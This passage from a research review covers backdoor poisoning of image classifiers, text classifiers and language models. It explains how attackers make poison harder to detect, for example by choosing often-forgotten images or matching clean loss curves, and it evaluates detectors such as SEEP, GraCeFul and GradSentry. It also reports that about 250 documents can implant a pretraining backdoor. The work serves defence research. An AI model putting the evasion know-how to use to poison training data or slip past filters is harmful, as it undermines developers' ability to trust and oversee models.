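Xia and colleagues found that an attacker who picks images the model often forgets needs only 47% to 75% of the usual number of poisoned images. This weakens several signals. The often-forgotten images don't have the steady low loss of easily learned poison, and because there are fewer of them, they affect the model more weakly early in training.

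For example, suppose the attacker replaces 500 random images with 235 selected ones, which lowers the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.47%. In the logistic regression example, a trigger must then be about 6.5 times as strong as a class feature for the model to learn it first, up from 4.4 times. A detector with unchanged error rates would flag the same number of clean images but fewer than half as many poisoned ones. These calculated figures leave out any difference between selected and random images.

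To select the images, the attacker must train a model on similar data and hope the defender's model forgets the same ones. This seems less reliable in some other settings, such as Lee and colleagues' tests on program code.

### Imitating a clean loss curve

A detector that flags both fast and slow learning is harder to evade, because the poison has to follow the same curve as clean data. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to match the curves by adjusting the trigger and the poisoning rate, but they expect this to take several rounds of complex training, which might make it impractical. An attack that optimises its trigger could also include a penalty for losses that look unusual in a practice model.

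Some ordinary attacks may come close to matching the signals of clean examples by accident. On the GTSRB traffic signs, a random-noise overlay still succeeded 67.3% of the time against BaDLoss, down from 98.5% without a defence. BaDLoss did not reduce the success rate of SIG, which went from 57.0% to 60.7%. On CIFAR-10, the random-noise overlay's success rate dropped to 1.7%, so any match depends on the dataset as well as the trigger.

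The more basic difficulty for the attacker is that they tune the poison on one training run and the defender uses another, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests this directly. The defence relies on an extra branch of the network to absorb the backdoor early, so the adaptive attack optimises a trigger that this branch learns poorly. In the attacker's own model, the trigger worked 55.6% of the time through the extra branch and 99.8% through the main one. But when the defender trained a new model, the extra branch still absorbed the poisoned examples at first.

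This supports the idea that the defender has a "home field" advantage, at least against triggers that depend on fine details of training. Cover examples and multiple target classes don't have this weakness, because they change which labels go with the trigger, and that affects every model trained on the data.

### Does a hidden attack have to be weak?

Li and colleagues argue that an attack is effective only if the model learns it quickly. If they are right, there is a limit to how well attackers can hide, because an attack that the model learns slowly should either fail more often or need much more poison.

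Within one type of attack, much of the evidence suggests that stronger attacks leave clearer signals. Increasing the share of BadNets images made their loss fall faster, and making the pattern more visible in the AGPD test raised both the attack success rate and the spread that AGPD measures. SIG, whose loss fell relatively slowly, worked 99.5% of the time with 10% poison but only 62.1% with 1%. The link also holds to some extent for individual images, since the trained model did not give the target label to about 60% of the WaNet images that Telltale missed.

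Across different types of attack, a faster drop in loss does not reliably mean a more successful attack. In experiments by Li and colleagues with 10% of the data poisoned, SIG and LBA were two of the three attacks whose loss fell most slowly, yet both worked at least 99% of the time. CL reached near-zero loss within two epochs at that rate, but with 1% poison it worked only 54.4% of the time, less often than SIG. TaCT and Adaptive Patch worked almost every time on CIFAR-10 with just 150 poisoned images, and early loss did not help detect them.

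The weak point in the argument is the assumption that if a model must learn the trigger, it must learn it early. An attack succeeds if the finished model follows the trigger, and the model has many epochs in which to learn it. Theoretical results about when a backdoor can exist don't require early learning either. The trigger also only needs to be easy to learn under the conditions in which the attacker will use it, which for TaCT means on one class of image.

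The trade-off still helps a defender who combines tests. Guo and colleagues describe two checks that miss different attacks. One compares each example's label with a label generated by the model, and it misses strong backdoors because the model has already learned to give the attacker's label. The other looks for outliers in the network's internal features, where strong backdoors stand out. An attacker who weakens the backdoor to evade the second check may then be caught by the first.

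### Who designs the tests

Most of the adaptive tests above were run by the people who built the defence. Such tests can reveal a failure, as the test with faint patterns did for AGPD, or show that a defence withstands the first obvious countermeasure, but they can't show how it would fare against an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against the all-to-all and rotation attacks, which already existed, and did not tune either one against their method. They counted detection as successful above 80%, so the 83.6% for rotation only just qualifies. An attacker could have started from that result and searched for a version of the attack that scored lower. The researchers warn that their analysis may lead to stronger attacks.

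Some researchers have also worked on both attacks and defences. Four of the six people who developed confusion training helped create Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend, and three helped create the rotation attack. *ASSET* has its biggest advantage over confusion training on Narcissus, an attack that came largely from the *ASSET* team. Researchers who know an attack well are good at testing against it, but they may also have had that attack in mind when they designed the defence.

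Results sometimes changed a great deal when another team ran the tests. *ASSET* reports good results across many attacks, but Gao and colleagues found that it missed about a third of the Adaptive Blend images. Their own adaptive test of Telltale is also incomplete, because it uses Adaptive Blend, which targets the network's internal features rather than the late loss curves that Telltale relies on.

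An independent attacker would start from the signal that the defence measures, use the published code, and report the best result after many attempts instead of the first. For each attempt, they would also record the number of altered images, the number of trial runs and the remaining success rate. One important experiment is to tune a trigger over many simulated training runs and then test it on a new one. The decoy-shortcut result shows that a trigger tuned against a single model may not transfer, but it does not show whether tuning over many runs would succeed.

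## Text classifiers and language models

The image classifiers in most of these tests trained on each photograph dozens or hundreds of times. Text models usually make far fewer passes over their training data. Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained network on their own examples for only about three epochs, and language model pretraining often uses each document only once.

| Signal | Three epochs of fine-tuning | One pass of pretraining |
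|---|---|---|
| Loss | Three readings per example | One reading, taken before the model trains on the example |
| Forgetting events | At most one per example | None |
| Gradient | Available at any epoch | Available, with extra computation for each document |
| Fit after deliberate disruption | Possible, but confusion training needs classes | Needs more training and another pass over the data |

Telltale caught trigger words in small text classifiers, but it needs many epochs after convergence, which neither schedule provides.

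A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token rather than outputting one class per example. Its training loss is the usual −ln p for the token that actually comes next, averaged over all the tokens. The defender therefore has no target class to look for with AGPD or confusion training, but does get a separate loss for every token.

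Averaging the loss over a document can hide a trigger's effect. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens switches from English to German right after a trigger. A model without the backdoor might give the first German token a probability of 0.01%, a loss of 9.2. After the model has learned the trigger, the probability might be 90% and the loss 0.1. That lowers the document's average loss by only 0.009, far less than the usual difference between ordinary documents. A defender who records every token's loss could see the drop, but would also see similar drops wherever clean text repeats a stock phrase, such as a copyright notice.

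### Seeds and neighbours in text classifiers

With only three readings per example, a defender can use the training record to find a few poisoned examples and a different signal to find the rest. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, score each example by

score = (1/E) · Σ_e 1/(1 − p_e)

where E is the number of epochs and p_e is the probability that the model gives the example's label at epoch e. When p is close to 1, 1 − p is almost equal to the loss, so the score is roughly an average of one divided by the loss.

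This score favours examples on which the model becomes extremely confident at least once. An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 scores 370, while one with 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 scores only 61, even though its average probability is higher. When He and colleagues used the average probability instead, the false positive rate in one test rose from 0.5% to 87.9%, because a few clean examples were among the first suspects.

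The 1% of examples with the highest scores become seeds, which are the first suspects. SEEP then finds each suspect's five nearest neighbours in the latent space of the model's last hidden layer and adds them to the suspects. It repeats this until the new neighbours lie in a region where the seeds are very sparse. A clean seed therefore adds other clean examples to the suspects, first its own neighbours and then theirs.

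The main tests fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained text network, with 20% of the data poisoned. The four triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a sentence structure (the syntactic trigger) and a pattern of synonyms. In the syntactic attack, the attacker paraphrases each text into a structure that is rare in the training data, such as "when it hits its mark, it's brilliant". The synonym attack, LWS, trains a second model to choose the substitutions. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples that SEEP caught, followed by its false positive rate.

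| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics | Question–sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100%, 0.3% | 99.9%, 2.6% | 99.9%, 12.4% | 100%, 0.03% |
| Fixed sentence | 100%, 0.03% | 99.96%, 10.1% | 99.9%, 23.0% | 100%, 0.3% |
| Syntactic | 99.9%, 5.8% | 99.6%, 9.8% | 99.8%, 7.6% | 98.4%, 0.7% |
| Synonyms (LWS) | 90.5%, 5.7% | 93.7%, 1.3% | 99.4%, 10.6% | 99.8%, 0.5% |

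The syntactic trigger was hardly more difficult than a rare word. After the model was retrained on the remaining film reviews, the trigger succeeded 10.0% of the time. A model that had never seen any poison misclassified 10.1% of the same test sentences as the attacker's label, so the backdoor had no measurable effect left. LWS still succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the unpoisoned model.

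Much of this success comes from the neighbour search rather than the training record. *SEEP* tests discarding the same number of examples by score alone, and the results depend on the trigger.

| Data and trigger | Attack success, score alone | Attack success, score and neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, fixed sentence | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Film reviews, synonyms | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| Question pairs, fixed sentence | 5.2% | 4.8% |
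| Question pairs, synonyms | 48.8% | 15.6% |

He and colleagues suggest that the model needs longer to connect the synonyms with the label, so three epochs don't produce a strong enough signal. The comparison left out the syntactic trigger, so it doesn't show whether the score alone is enough for that trigger.

On the same data, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on early loss throughout, cut attack success to 1% or less in seven of the 16 combinations of trigger and dataset. In the other nine, the attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time. The defence did not consistently fail on either simple or complex triggers. On film reviews it stopped the rare words and the fixed sentence but not the other two triggers, and on news topics it stopped only those other two. For the syntactic trigger, attack success was 0% on news topics and 100% on offensive posts.

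SEEP also worked when He and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data with LWS, leaving attack success rates of 26.3% on film reviews and 29.6% on question pairs. At lower poisoning rates, its first step must wrongly select some clean examples if the defender still takes 1% of the data as seeds. If 0.1% of the data are poisoned, at least nine in ten seeds are clean.

### Gradients of fine-tuning examples

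Generative models answer in free text, so a detector needs something other than a class to compare. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, a method that uses each fine-tuning example's gradient at the output layer. This layer turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GraCeFul computes the gradients before fine-tuning starts, so it measures how each example would change the model, not how the example behaves over time.

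For Llama-2-7B, this gradient is a table of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which is related to the Fourier transform in Telltale, and keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result. It then compresses this to 32 numbers per example, sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. On one dataset this took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for fine-tuning.

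Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering. They measure how evenly a gradient spreads over different directions, using its 16 largest singular values σ, which give the gradient's strength along each direction:

entropy = −Σ_j q_j · ln q_j / ln 16, with q_j = σ_j / Σ_l σ_l

The result is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. GradSentry flags examples that score above a threshold. It sets the threshold in the gap between two peaks in the scores, or at 0.7 if it finds no clear gap. The table shows results with 10% poison on four question-answering datasets. The ranges cover four triggers, and the shares are calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores.

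| Dataset | GraCeFul: caught | Poisoned share of flagged | GradSentry: caught | Poisoned share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90% | 100% | 100% | 54–58% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | over 99% |
| CoQA | 99–100% | 100% | 100% | over 99% |
| NQ | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | about 95% |

In GradSentry's tests, no attack worked on models trained on data it had filtered. It caught all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, while GraCeFul, which always discards the smaller cluster, failed once poisoned examples were the majority. The two methods come from the same research group.

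#### What these gradients may be measuring

In all of these tests, the attacker appends the same ending to a normal answer, telling the reader to click a link for more information. That may explain more of the results than the trigger does. The output-layer gradient of an answer with T tokens is

G = (1/T) · Σ_j (p_j − t_j) h_jᵀ

where h_j is the model's internal vector just before token j, and p_j − t_j is the same output gradient as in an image classifier, with the correct token as the label. Each token adds one direction, so G has at most T nonzero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, an answer of four tokens cannot score above ln 4/ln 16 = 0.5, and no answer shorter than seven tokens can pass the 0.7 threshold. The appended ending adds about a dozen tokens.

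Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to the model having to answer normally and learn the trigger at the same time. Answer length could produce the same gap on datasets with short answers. The results are nearly the same whether the trigger is a rare word or a passage rewritten in the style of the Bible, which fits a score that depends on the answer. One could test this by appending a harmless sentence of the same length to some clean answers and checking whether GradSentry flags them. Clean examples could also score high on datasets with long answers.

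GraCeFul has a similar weakness, because a fixed ending pushes the same token scores in every poisoned example. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests a harder attack, poisoning 5% of 5,000 instruction examples so that a short prefix changes the sentiment of the response. Methods that compare training gradients with the gradient of an observed bad output consistently did poorly, while a method that also uses internal representations was nearly perfect. These methods start from a known bad output, as GAS does, so the test doesn't directly refute GraCeFul, but it does show that gradients can fail when clean and poisoned examples look alike.

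#### Small added matrices

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Wu and colleagues used a rank of 4, which gives B and A together about 33,000 numbers for a layer where W has 16.8 million. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so only B has a nonzero gradient before training.

This much smaller gradient can be enough to detect poison, depending on the layer and on how the defender summarises the gradient. GraCeFul still stopped all three attacks on FreebaseQA when it used B from the last attention layer, but when it used B from the first layer, the attacks succeeded between 60% and 99% of the time. Even with the best LoRA matrix Zhao and colleagues tried, only about one in seven of the examples GradSentry flagged was poisoned.

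Two other recent defences take their measurements from models that have already been trained. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) combines gradients and attention to score the inputs that a finished model receives. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) filters fine-tuning examples, but its "trajectory" is the first five steps of an already fine-tuned model's output, not the course of its training.

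#### Examples that are harmless alone

Scoring each example separately can also miss what a model learns from the dataset as a whole. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small poisoned set that fails to plant a backdoor alone can do so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In their toy model, the clean examples rule out other explanations for the unusual outputs, so the trigger remains the best predictor. A defender who fine-tunes a model on only the suspect examples could therefore find no backdoor and wrongly clear them.

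### Two hundred and fifty documents

The strongest evidence on poisoning during pretraining comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

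The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest, yet the backdoor still worked. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

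This agrees with Manoj and Blum's proof, in which the required number of poisoned examples doesn't grow with the size of the clean dataset. It fits less well with defences that expect the model to learn the poison early. Anthropic's plots for 250 poisoned documents show almost no effect during roughly the first half of training or longer, depending on the model. The backdoor appeared only after a model had seen at least about 100 poisoned documents. The loss on each of those documents was measured only once, before the model had the backdoor, so it can't show that the model had learned it.

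Loss readings taken later in training would also mislead a defender who looks for low loss in this attack. The attacker picks each gibberish token at random from about 200,000, so no model can predict one with a probability above about 1 in 200,000. The loss on each of these tokens is therefore about 12.2, however well the model has learned the trigger. The poisoned documents might stand out for their high loss, but so might clean pages full of serial numbers or encoded data. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, and the poisoned documents for it could consist entirely of fluent text.

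The defender could get more readings by saving copies of the model and running each one over all the data again, which would take about a third of the training run's compute per copy.

### What the share means for a filter

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. That is roughly 155 million documents if clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, which average 1,680 tokens. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical filter that catches all 250 poisoned documents.

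| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,550,000 | 0.016% |
| 0.1% | 155,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.01% | 15,500 | 1.6% |
| 0.00016% | about 250 | 50% |

GradSentry's best result corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.02%, which would mean wrongly flagging more than 30,000 clean documents. Tests of the usual size are too small to measure the 0.00016% rate in the last row. If a filter flagged none of 4,500 clean examples, its true false positive rate could still be almost 0.07%, about 400 times that rate. Showing a rate of 0.00016% would take a test on nearly two million clean documents with no false positives.

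A false positive rate of 1% may be acceptable if the goal is only to delete the poison, unless the lost documents are concentrated in a rare language or subject. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents might have stopped the attack, since it would have left 100, which were not enough in these experiments. The attacker could respond by adding more documents. If a filter catches 90%, an attacker who adds 2,500 would still have 250 in the data. Anthropic notes that the main difficulty for attackers is getting any material into the training data, so once they have a way in, writing ten times as much may take little extra effort.

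Souly and colleagues leave defences to future work, and none of SEEP, GraCeFul or GradSentry has been shown to work on a pretraining corpus. Zhao and colleagues say pretraining needs further investigation. If GradSentry's score depends on the length of the answer, the signal could disappear in pretraining, which computes a loss on every token of documents that almost all have far more than 16 tokens. *PoTS* (2025) checks whole training steps for tampering by the people running the training. It can detect poison that makes up at least about 10% of the examples in a step, but one of the 250 poisoned documents would make up only 0.1% of a batch of 1,000.

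Researchers could start with the smallest model in the study, which takes less compute to train. It needs about 12 billion tokens, or some seven million documents of the same length. They could plant 250 poisoned documents in that set, record the loss of every token, score each document's gradient at a few checkpoints, and report how many clean documents rank above the poisoned ones. They would have to repeat the test with fluent poison, since gibberish is unusually easy to spot. Even a good result would not settle whether the method works for larger models or more harmful behaviours, because Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for either.
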